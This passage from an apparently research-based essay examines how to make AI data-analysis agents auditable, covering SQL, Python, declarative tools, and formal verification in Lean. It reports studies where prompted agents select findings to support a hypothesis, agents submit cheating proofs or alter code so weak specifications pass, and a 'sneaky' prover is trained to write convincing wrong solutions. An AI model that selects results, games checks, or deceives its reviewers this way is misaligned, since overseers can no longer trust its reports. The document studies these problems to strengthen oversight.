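### Pushing an agent towards a result

Bertran and colleagues put agents under more direct pressure. In 4,946 runs on three datasets, their prompts ranged from describing a hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for support. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor read the full transcripts, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs from the two prompts that asked for support and less than a quarter of the others. These rejections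 reduced the effect of the prompts but didn't remove it.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) returned to the immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each for every prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10% of runs that immigration reduces support for social policy. When instructed to select findings that supported the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs. Its calculations and estimates hardly changed, but it drew a different conclusion from them.

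The experiments disagree about whether a belief alone is enough:

| | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of a request for support |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | opposing conclusions | not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | small | large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | no clear effect | large for Claude Code, small for Codex |

A possible explanation is that Miao's agents had to look at a hundred results and pick one, which gave a belief many chances to influence the outcome. Alizadeh's agents, by contrast, wrote a plan first and reported many estimates. The experiments also used different models, so this is only a guess. If the guess is right, an organisation should be most careful with agents that explore freely and then report a single figure.

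### When the query itself asks a model

Some queries don't show the whole calculation, even if the agent ran them once and reported the result. Examples include queries that use semantic operators, which are operations that someone describes in ordinary language and a language model carries out. *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (Tang, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of medical records, where an ordinary query can find entries that contain the word "fever", while a semantic filter can also find "high temperature" and "febrile condition". A semantic join can match "Type II Diabetes" in one table with "adult-onset diabetes" in another. LOTUS, DocETL and Palimpzest are research systems for writing such queries.

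Suppose the refunds table has a column with the customer's reason, and the manager wants to know how much the company refunded because of delivery problems:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM refunds
WHERE ask_model('Was this a delivery problem?', reason) = 'yes';
```

Here `ask_model` stands for a function that sends the question and the customer's reason to a language model. The refund of 50 has the reason "arrived two weeks late", and the refund of 30 has "box was crushed". The total is 80 if the model counts the crushed box as a delivery problem and 50 if it doesn't. The plan is easy to read, but the model's judgement of each row is not, as with the query that matched processors with motherboards. If the reader asks the model for its reasons, the explanation has all the weaknesses described above.

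People can also select a result in new ways, by choosing the model and the wording of the question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined research in which language models label texts and researchers then test hypotheses on the labels. Even with only the seven best models, someone who chose the model and prompt deliberately could get a significant result for 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. They could also hide or distort the difference for 68.1% of the hypotheses where one did exist.

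LOTUS can give a statistical guarantee of accuracy for some of its operators. The user sets an accuracy target and an acceptable chance of missing it, and the system can then use a cheaper model for the easier rows. However, accuracy here means agreement with a stronger reference model. If the reference model is wrong about the crushed box, the total will be wrong even if the system meets its target.

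A reviewer can get a more useful guarantee by having the system save the model's answer for every row and checking a random sample by hand. If 4 answers in a sample of 100 are wrong, the error rate for the whole table is probably between 1% and 10%. The reviewer should check the largest refunds separately, because one mistake there could matter more than many small ones.

### Tying the answer to the query

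An organisation can prevent invented figures by having software fill in the numbers. The agent writes its report with a blank and a query for each figure. The software runs the queries, inserts the results and records which version of the data it used. Only query results can go in the blanks. The same rule would exclude the values that agents paste into spreadsheets in place of formulas.

Claude Code's jump from 10% to 90% shows that the conclusion needs similar treatment. An agent could state in advance that it will call a hypothesis supported only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant, and the software could apply that rule. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code mostly changed its conclusions by leaving out such a rule, and seldom by weakening it. In an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, they report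 that under the neutral prompt, Claude Code included an explicit rule in 12 of 20 plans and Codex never included one.

### Keeping the discarded attempts

Human analysts rarely record everything they try, but the software that runs an agent can log every query automatically. The log should cover all of a user's sessions, because otherwise someone could start ten agents and keep only the most convenient report. It should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

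Few people will read a hundred discarded analyses, so Miao and colleagues propose a number that summarises them. The m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among analyses that reviewers would accept. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

*m* = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*)

For example, if 3 of 200 acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03. The researchers collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question for about $100 and compared them with human teams' published results. If the teams had chosen their analyses at random from the same range, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant results.

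A low m-value is a reason to question a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. If 99 of 100 agents joined the refunds to the orders before totalling them, the one correct figure, 220, would have an m-value of 0.02. Miao's team leaves out analyses with major errors, but that helps only if the reviewers notice the faulty join.

### Choosing the query before seeing the result

Scientists try to prevent selective reporting through preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before seeing the results. An agent could similarly submit its query before it has access to the data. Gao and Xiao built a system that tests published papers in this order. One agent lists the choices the researchers could have made, another decides which are valid before anyone has calculated an estimate, and a third runs every valid combination. In ten papers, the direction of the effect mostly held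 up, but statistical significance often didn't. Five of the papers contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

A plan helps only if someone compares it with what the agent did. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's plans implied an average of 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 53. People can also cheat by trying an analysis in secret and registering it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that a result selected this way may still look reproducible, because rerunning the same prompt on the same model may give a similar output. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which nobody outside its developer can have tried yet.

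An agent that hasn't seen the data will also make more mistakes like confusing "French" with "France", because it doesn't know how the database stores its values. One compromise is to let it develop the query on a copy of the data with the order amounts shuffled. It can then learn how the table records countries and empty values, but not which filter would give the most favorable total.

For routine figures, a company may have already made most of the choices. If its semantic layer defines net sales, someone set that definition before this month's orders came in. An agent that requests `net_sales` by `region` has little left to choose except the period.

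## What does an agent give up by avoiding general-purpose code?

An agent that can only request `net_sales` by `region` has few chances to go wrong, but it also can't do much else. Suppose the manager wants to deduct only refunds that customers have received, and only an outside payment service knows which ones those are. The agent has to look up every refund, which takes a few lines of Python:

```python
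paid = []
for refund in refunds:
    if payment_service.get_status(refund) == "paid":
        paid.append(refund)
```

A script can contact an outside service, which standard SQL cannot do, and try again if the service fails. It can also open files in almost any format and use free statistics libraries. Tang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who extracts figures from a graph database with queries but then needs a machine learning library to fit a regression.

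Without Python, an agent would be unable to do some tasks. It might also do others less accurately, because language models learn from far more Python than code in any small language. In recent tests, this loss of accuracy was severe for rare languages and small or absent for SQL.

### Acting through code

Many agents act through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs in a fixed format, usually JSON. Software runs the function, and the model reads the result before it writes the next call. To check 500 refunds this way, the agent has to write 500 calls, whereas a script can check them all with one loop.

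*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared agents acting through Python with agents acting through JSON on 82 tasks, most of which required several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded on 74% of tasks with Python and 52% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models tested.

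Newer models mostly show the same pattern. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released up to July 2026, and 11 did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. The other three, all older, did 20 to 27 percentage points worse with scripts because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to make more than about 70 at once in JSON, but its scripts made all 100. The functions in this test only recorded their inputs, so the test shows that models can write the calls but not how well they handle real results.

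Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used simulated services that did return data, such as billing records and chat messages. Three models each attempted 119 tasks:

| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with scripts | Scripts, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Scripts also used 70–90% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine the cost, because intermediate results no longer passed through the model. Chance could explain Gemma's small gain. For the last column, Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns, such as a list of records with certain fields. Without them, the two weaker models did worse with scripts than with ordinary tool calls.

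Using a script to call tools can make an agent harder to audit. The transcript may contain only the script and its final output, rather than every result the agent would have received from direct tool calls, so the organisation has to log the individual calls separately.

For ordinary programming, the choice matters little. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Patel et al., 2026) tested agents that could act only by running code, and reports that this restriction changed pass rates by less than three percentage points.

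### The same questions in SQL and Python

Whether SQL or Python works better for answering questions about tables depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 1,534 questions from BIRD and had models answer each one with an SQL query and with a Pandas script that read the same tables from files. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) introduced DataGovBench, a benchmark built from government data with tables averaging 210,000 rows, and compared the two languages on 145 questions.

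| Benchmark | Model | Correct with SQL | Correct with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 52.9% | 36.0% |
| BIRD | Qwen3-Max | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| BIRD, with clarifications | Qwen3-Max | 80.1% | 73.2% |
| DataGovBench | GPT-4o | 14.5% | 30.3% |
| DataGovBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 54.5% |

Each benchmark probably favours the language its makers used for the reference answers. BIRD's reference answers were in SQL, and Hu's team wrote Python versions that reproduced the database's behaviour, including how it treats empty values. A script that made a different reasonable choice could therefore be marked wrong. DataGovBench's reference answers came from Python code that language models wrote and people corrected.

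In the BIRD test, faulty logic accounted for 17.5% of the errors in Python but only 0.3% of those in SQL. A script has to spell out steps that a database engine handles by itself, and small models struggled with this. But wrong filter conditions were the most common mistake in both languages. They made up about a third of errors, often because the model had misread the question.

Models could ask about anything unclear, and another model that had seen the reference query answered them. Hu and colleagues conclude that SQL and Python perform equally well once the question is clear. That was true of a medium-sized model, but Qwen3-Max scored seven points higher with SQL. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily lose accuracy by writing SQL when the data are already in a database. If the data are in messy files, Python may well be better.

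### Languages with little training data

Models are much worse at writing code in languages that are rare in their training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 227 hard programming tasks translated into nine languages. GitHub had 21.5 million public projects in Python, 22,200 in Racket and 400 in MoonBit. The models solved 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27–84% in five less common languages, including Racket, and 0–1% in the new languages MoonBit and Gleam. All nine are general-purpose languages, so the gap has little to do with declarative style.

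Small declarative languages often have the same problem. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 domain-specific languages, with uses ranging from database queries to chip design. On average, the language's own checker accepted 31.4% of the programs, but only 11.6% did what the task required, so almost two thirds of the accepted programs were wrong. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in correctness, and the choice of model only 8%.

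The models never succeeded in Nextflow, a dataflow language for biological data. They also almost always failed to write behaviour trees, which specify what a robot should do under which conditions. Many of the trees were valid files, but their conditions and actions were arranged wrongly. However, the researchers gave the models no documentation in these tests and didn't include the leading commercial models. When they supplied documentation and feedback from the checker for five of the languages, correctness rose by 16 percentage points on average.

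Larger and newer models don't remove the problem. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests with FORM, a language for algebra in physics. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on two of the three benchmarks. The best model, GLM-5.3, completed 47% of the tasks on the third, which were closer to ordinary programming.

An organisation should therefore be careful about asking agents to write in a language just because people find it easier to read. Jayvee, the pipeline language that students understood better than Python, is far rarer than SQL. If agents make more mistakes in Jayvee, those mistakes could cancel out the benefit to reviewers.

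A simple language can still work if the prompt explains it. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed a language for data pipelines in which each operation has only one form and must name its result:

```
STEP select_large:
    FILTER refunds WHERE amount > 50 INTO large_refunds
STEP add_up:
    AGGREGATE large_refunds COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS total INTO summary
```

Claude 3.5 Haiku had never seen Anka, but learned it from a guide of about 100 lines. It solved all ten multi-step tasks in Anka and six in Python. The Python failures most often came from reusing a variable name and losing an intermediate result, which Anka's named steps prevent. Python did better on tasks with complicated conditions (100% against 90%). The experiment used small, older models and tasks Anka's designer chose, so it shows that the approach can work, but not how often.

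### Named operations instead of scripts

In *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026) argue that a model shouldn't write the program at all. They work at Kitware, which develops ParaView, software for analysing and displaying scientific simulations. Many earlier systems had a model write a Python script for ParaView to answer an engineer's question, such as whether the air separates from the upper surface of a wing. But checking a 40-line script takes the same expertise that the engineer lacked to write one.

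Scripts can also fail without reporting an error. One simulation program stores skin friction, the drag of air along a surface, as `Cf`, and another stores it as `wallShearStress`. A script written for the first may run on data from the second and produce empty or wrong results.

The Kitware system gives the model 38 operations that developers wrote in advance. For the wing, the model might plan to extract the skin friction on the upper surface and then find where it changes sign. An engineer can understand this plan without knowing Python. Ordinary code performs the operations, and the model explains the results. The model can also consult a file where experts list what to measure for each phenomenon and what the measurements mean.

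Lee and colleagues tested the file with GPT-4o-mini and found that it made no measurable difference to which operations the model chose. On 34 questions about interpreting results, though, accuracy rose from 41% to 56% when the model received the whole file, and to 91% when it received just the one relevant fact. The researchers didn't have a model write scripts for the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether named operations are better than scripts.

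Lee and colleagues' case against scripts therefore rests mainly on reasoning. A model that chooses from a fixed list can't successfully call a function that doesn't exist, which is an advantage. But some of the old problems remained. In one trial, the model asked for a field called "Pressure" that was named `p` in the file, and the operation returned nothing. Lee and colleagues also object that a script runs once and gives the model nothing to reason about, but agents like those Wang and colleagues tested run some code, read the result and then write more.

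A plan can also be clear when its result is unreliable. In one example, an operation measured the boundary layer, the thin layer of slower air next to a wing, and returned a value that fitted neither smooth nor turbulent flow. The simulation was too coarse there, with only three or four cells across the layer. An engineer could understand and approve the step "measure the boundary layer", then draw a false conclusion from the number.

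The biggest limitation is that an agent that has only these operations can't calculate anything they don't provide. To add a second type of analysis, the developers wrote four operations in about 400 lines of Python. As with a semantic layer, this work is worthwhile if many people use the operations.

### Escape hatches

Designers of declarative tools often deal with missing operations by adding an escape hatch, which lets the user run ordinary code from inside the declarative form. Ansible, a tool for setting up servers, is a good example. Carreira and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of developers in which it was the most widely used tool of its kind. Users describe the state they want a server to be in, but they can also give it commands:

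```yaml
- name: Backup folder exists
  file:
    path: /backups
    state: directory

- name: Create backup folder
  shell: mkdir /backups
```

The first task specifies a result. Ansible creates the folder if it is missing and otherwise does nothing, so running the task twice is harmless. The second task is a command that fails when run again because the folder already exists. Ansible can preview the first task, but it normally skips shell commands in a preview because it can't predict their effects.

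People often use imperative code within declarative tools. Davulcu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kokuryo and colleagues, in which about half of the Ansible code examined still used imperative modules. The share of imperative steps could be much smaller, since a file with fifty declarative tasks and one shell command may count as using them. Red Hat, the company behind Ansible, says in its guide to good practice that "Declarative is always better than imperative - most of the time."

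An agent might use the escape hatch even more than people do, because its training data are full of shell commands. It could then deliver a file that looks declarative but whose important steps are all commands. So that reviewers don't have to search for them, a program can list every shell task, just as it can list typed numbers in a spreadsheet. The agent can also be required to explain why no existing operation would do. If the same explanation keeps coming up, the developers know which operation to add.

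### A declarative outline with small scripts inside

A better way to include ordinary code is to keep the overall calculation declarative and use small functions for the parts it can't express. Suppose refund amounts arrive as text, such as "$1,050.00". The agent could write one Python function to convert them:

```python
def parse_amount(text: str) -> float:
    return float(text.replace("$", "").replace(",", ""))
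```

The database administrator can make this function available in SQL, and the query can then use it like a built-in one:

```sql
SELECT order_id, SUM(parse_amount(amount_text)) AS refunded
FROM refunds
GROUP BY order_id;
```

The function is small enough to test with a few examples. A reviewer who tries the European format "1.050,00" will find that it returns 1.05 instead of 1,050. The function is also typed, so its first line states that it takes text and returns a number. Rai's results suggest that such descriptions help weaker models as well as readers.

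Finally, the function changes nothing outside itself and always gives the same output for the same input. The database can therefore call it in any order. A program that compares two versions of the query can treat `parse_amount` as an unknown but fixed function, and may be able to prove that they give the same results without analysing the Python. Python doesn't enforce these properties, so the function should run in a sandbox without access to files or the internet.

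The check with the payment service can't meet these conditions, because a refund's status may change from day to day. The agent can instead run the loop first and save the statuses in a dated table. The query for net sales then reads that table, so an auditor can rerun it later without contacting the service.

*ProSPy* (2026) presents an agent that fetches data with SQL, saves them as files and does the final calculation in Python. Using Python gives the agent more flexibility, but an auditor can no longer trace the reported figure to its source rows through SQL alone. Agents should do the final calculation in SQL when they can.

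A script can also contain declarative parts. The scripts in Rai's experiment call named tools, and an agent could similarly write a loop that applies one of ParaView's named operations to a hundred simulations. The reviewer would have to check the loop but not the code inside the operation. Researchers still need to test whether people catch more errors in such mixed designs than in ordinary scripts.

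### Which work suits which form?

Declarative forms suit work where someone can state the desired result in advance and an engine already knows how to produce it.

| Work | What the agent can declare | What needs a script or a log |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about tables | an SQL query | reading messy files, calling outside services |
| Building a financial model | spreadsheet formulas | importing data |
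| Setting up servers | the desired state | unusual repairs |
| Managing permissions | access rules | checking who has left the company |
| Exploring unfamiliar data | each query, but not the whole search | the order of the attempts |
| Negotiating with a supplier | limits on what the agent may offer | the messages |
| Long tasks on websites | forbidden actions and required approvals | every action and its result |

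Exploratory work is hard to declare in advance because each result determines the next question. An agent investigating why sales fell in North may need dozens of quick scripts to find out whether the cause is prices, refunds or missing data. If it concludes that refunds were the cause, it can then write a clean query for the refund figures, which a reviewer can check without reading the earlier scripts.

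An agent negotiating with a supplier can't know the supplier's replies in advance. A company could still set declarative limits, such as a rule that the agent may never agree to pay more than $10,000 without a manager's approval, and software can enforce that rule on every offer. But someone has to read the messages to find out whether the agent could have got a better price or whether it misled the supplier.

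## Can declarative output keep oversight workable when AI produces more than people can read?

A manager who can read the messages from one negotiation can't read those from ten thousand. Some AI work is already too long for anyone to read. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a language a computer can check. Reading those lines at 1,000 an hour would take one person about six and a half years of full-time work.

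Declarative output might solve this problem, according to an argument with three steps:

1. People can keep overseeing AI if checking its work costs much less than doing it.
2. A short specification costs less to check than the code that carries it out.
3. People should therefore read the specifications and leave the code to machines, which can prove that it meets them.

Each step holds for some kinds of work and fails for others.

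### Checking has to cost less than doing

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods of scalable oversight assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only seconds. To check the bare answer "North 220", however, a reader has to repeat the calculation. The effort of checking therefore depends partly on what the agent hands over.

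Even if each task takes little effort to check, checking all of them may take more effort than people can manage. Suppose checking takes 1% of the effort of doing the work. If AI does a thousand times as much work as people did before, checking all of it takes ten times the effort that people used to spend doing the work. To keep up, people need an artifact that doesn't get longer as the amount of work it covers grows.

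SQL is declarative, and a query for net sales is the same length whether it covers three orders or three million. Almost nobody reads the plan that the database engine makes from the query, because the engine has a long record of running other queries correctly. A program that an agent has just written has no such record, so people need another reason to believe that it meets its specification.

### Any program that meets the specification

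In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala proposes a machine-checked proof as that reason, and argues that a specification should be exact enough that any program meeting it is acceptable. A company can test a specification by asking whether it would accept any program its biggest competitor wrote to meet it.

Suppose a competitor writes a company's sales report program, and the company specifies only that the report must list every region once and that no region's net sales may exceed its sales. The competitor could deliver a program that reports zero for every region. If the company adds that net sales are the region's order amounts minus the refunds on those orders, the competitor has to deliver the right figures but could still write a program that takes a week to run. Chlipala therefore wants specifications to include requirements on speed.

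Chlipala accepts that the specification can be wrong even when the program is proved to meet it, above all in how it describes the other systems that the program deals with. If the specification assumes that the refunds table lists each refund once, the proof doesn't help when the table contains duplicates. Developers can test such assumptions, and they can run some specifications on examples before any program exists.

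Large programs have many components, and each needs its own specification. Chlipala argues that people don't have to get all of these right, because trying to prove the whole program correct exposes errors in the component specifications. For instance, if the specification of a currency converter allowed it to round to the nearest dollar, nobody could prove that the final total is correct to the cent. This is a good reason to read the top-level specification first. But the proof only exposes errors that affect properties the top-level specification mentions.

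### What AI can already prove

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write whole software projects and prove them correct. The researchers translated 43 projects, from Python libraries to distributed systems, into the proof language Lean. The agents had to write the functions and prove that the code met every specification.

One of the specifications, for a simple bank, requires that for every ledger and every account number not yet in it, creating the account gives it a balance of zero. A program that erased every other account's balance whenever it opened a new one would also meet this specification. Ruling out such programs takes many specifications, and the 43 projects have 2,705 of them for 743 functions.

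The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project, but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. An agent with Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. Agents failed most often (47.1% of the time) on statements that an output accounts for all the relevant inputs. The statement a manager would want about net sales, that every refund counts once, is of this kind.

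For single functions, proof is no longer the main obstacle. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. The best systems in the benchmark's original evaluation had solved one problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 problems without defects such as a missing condition. AI agents judged whether the specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

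Proof checkers also need some protection against cheating. In Vero, the grading software rejected the best agent's proof as cheating for 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to prove. The software copies only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh version of the project and refuses proofs that rest on assumptions the agent added. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

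### Is the specification really shorter?

The second step of the argument is most convincing for large proofs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents an AI-written proof of 43.1 million lines. To understand what it proves, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the proof is over 7,000 times as long.

Ordinary software can be very different. The projects in Vero have 63 specifications on average, most of which probably take several lines. In the median project, the best agent wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. The comparison is rough because it sets a mean against a median, but it suggests that someone who reads the specifications can skip the proof but may still have to read as much text as there is code.

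Chlipala expects the largest savings where programmers have put a lot of work into speed. The Vero experiment offers some support for this. In five cases, an agent swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. The specifications left the choice of algorithm open, so a company that needed the speed would have had to include that requirement.

A short text can also be slow to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a new way to write specifications but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether people find it more readable. It plans to compare five specifications, each written in two formal languages and in ordinary mathematical notation. The mathematical version is included because most readers will know one of the formal languages much better than the other.

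In an older experiment, reported in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues gave 41 students a formal specification either as pure text or combined with UML, a standard set of software diagrams. The students worked faster with the diagrams, which suggests that notation matters. The experiment compared only two kinds of specification, so it doesn't show whether either is quicker to read than code.

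### Does the formal statement match what people meant?

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, a more limited result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but readers might assume that a computer has checked the main theorem unless they compare its statement with the one in the code.

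Even a statement of the right theorem can be wrong in a small detail. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. An example from Xena amounts to this line:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` stands for the whole numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof, which is how most people would discover the mistake.

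A failed proof exposes a statement that is too strong, but not one that is too weak. Suppose a company wants to prove that its agent follows the refund policy described earlier, under which requests from North for more than 100 go to a manager:

| Rule for every refund request | Error | Result of trying to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| If the region is North and the amount is over 100, the request goes to a manager | none | works for a correct program |
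| The region is North, the amount is over 100, and the request goes to a manager | too strong, since a request for 80 breaks it | fails for every program |
| If the region is North and the amount is over 1,000, the request goes to a manager | too weak, since a request for 500 can skip the manager | works for a correct program and for some wrong ones |

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from mathematics, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One Lean version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true because a point can be compared with itself. Current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept both.

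The translation can also hide a mistake that someone needs to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean couldn't process a step with that error, so the system silently corrected it, and Lean checked the corrected step instead of the student's.

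A reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a formal statement gets its meaning from surrounding material and unstated conventions. In November, Xena described a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. For the classification of finite simple groups, the author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence for those definitions was that the proof had succeeded, since wrong definitions would probably have made a true theorem false. But a successful proof is much better evidence against errors that make a statement too strong than against errors that make it too weak.

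### How often are specifications wrong?

Errors are common even in specifications that experts wrote. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then", as in the second rule about refunds. In 12, the computer grouped the parts of a formula differently than its author intended. In 21, the specification was based on a misreading of the English description.

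Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these faulty specifications. In most of the other cases, an agent wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened more often when the error made the specification weaker. Agents found more of the errors when they wrote their own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference.

Other collections contain fewer errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), researchers found mistakes in 21 of the 300 problems they reviewed from an automatically generated collection. Attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one more. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that 169 of 188 AI-written specifications were correct or at least defensible. The differences don't show whether people or AI write better specifications, because the problems and the standards of review also differed.

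*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a collection of mathematics problems that researchers use to test AI. Nobody could prove 16 of the problems as stated. Others were easier than the originals because they left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. An AI that solves the easier version gets credit for the original, and a reader can't see the difference from the proof alone.

The worst specifications place no useful constraint on what the code does. *Spec-Harness* (2026) analysed 14,934 specifications written by AI models and older tools, all of which had passed an automated check of the code against the specification. Of these, 25.7% either had no condition on the result or came with code that the model had changed. For one tool, 90.7% of the specifications that did have a condition on the result applied only to inputs that never legitimately occur. Similarly, a specification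 for net sales could guarantee correct totals only for orders with a negative amount.

A verifier's approval is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked the specification. Software can do some of that checking. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, property-based tests, which try a specification on many generated inputs, caught errors in two specifications that an AI judge had passed. But the testing software can also malfunction. In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), 469 AI-written specifications did not pass a set of automatic tests, and in 357 of those cases the testing software itself had produced an error.

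### Training models to write work that people can check

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner's team at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics. They first trained a large model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were usually correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right made nearly twice as many errors with this model's solutions as with the original model's.

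The researchers then trained the large model (the prover) against a small model (the verifier) that had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. The prover alternated between a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions so that old tricks stopped working.

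The training made the helpful solutions easier for people to judge, even though the rewards came from a small model and not from people. By the end, people judged these solutions as accurately as they judged the original model's. But the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports scores of 60% with this training and 80% with rewards for correctness alone.

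The sneaky solutions also improved. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution calculated 9 × 5 as 36, which is easy to catch. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, but it mistranslates the question, multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three. A wrong specification contains the same kind of error, which no calculator or proof checker will find. People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the experiment had design flaws.

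In a small experiment, Kim and Lee found a way to avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes with training a model to write checkable solutions. They trained one model to solve problems and then a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. The models were small and old, and the researchers didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the model trained in the ordinary game may have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing a solution.

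An answer may not depend on a rewritten solution, just as it may not depend on any other explanation produced after it. A clean query that an agent writes after exploring the data avoids this problem if the report takes its figure from the query.

### What common rewards teach

Companies usually train models to write SQL by running each query and giving a reward of 1 if the result matches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A clear query in named steps and a tangled 300-line query earn the same reward if they return the same table, so this training does not reward readability.

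The reward doesn't even guarantee that the query is right. Many of the matching results that Zhu and Choi examined came from wrong queries, and the share of wrong queries among them did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the model had to find the average value of a customer's orders, but its query averaged the prices of individual items. The customer had bought only one item per order, so the two averages matched.

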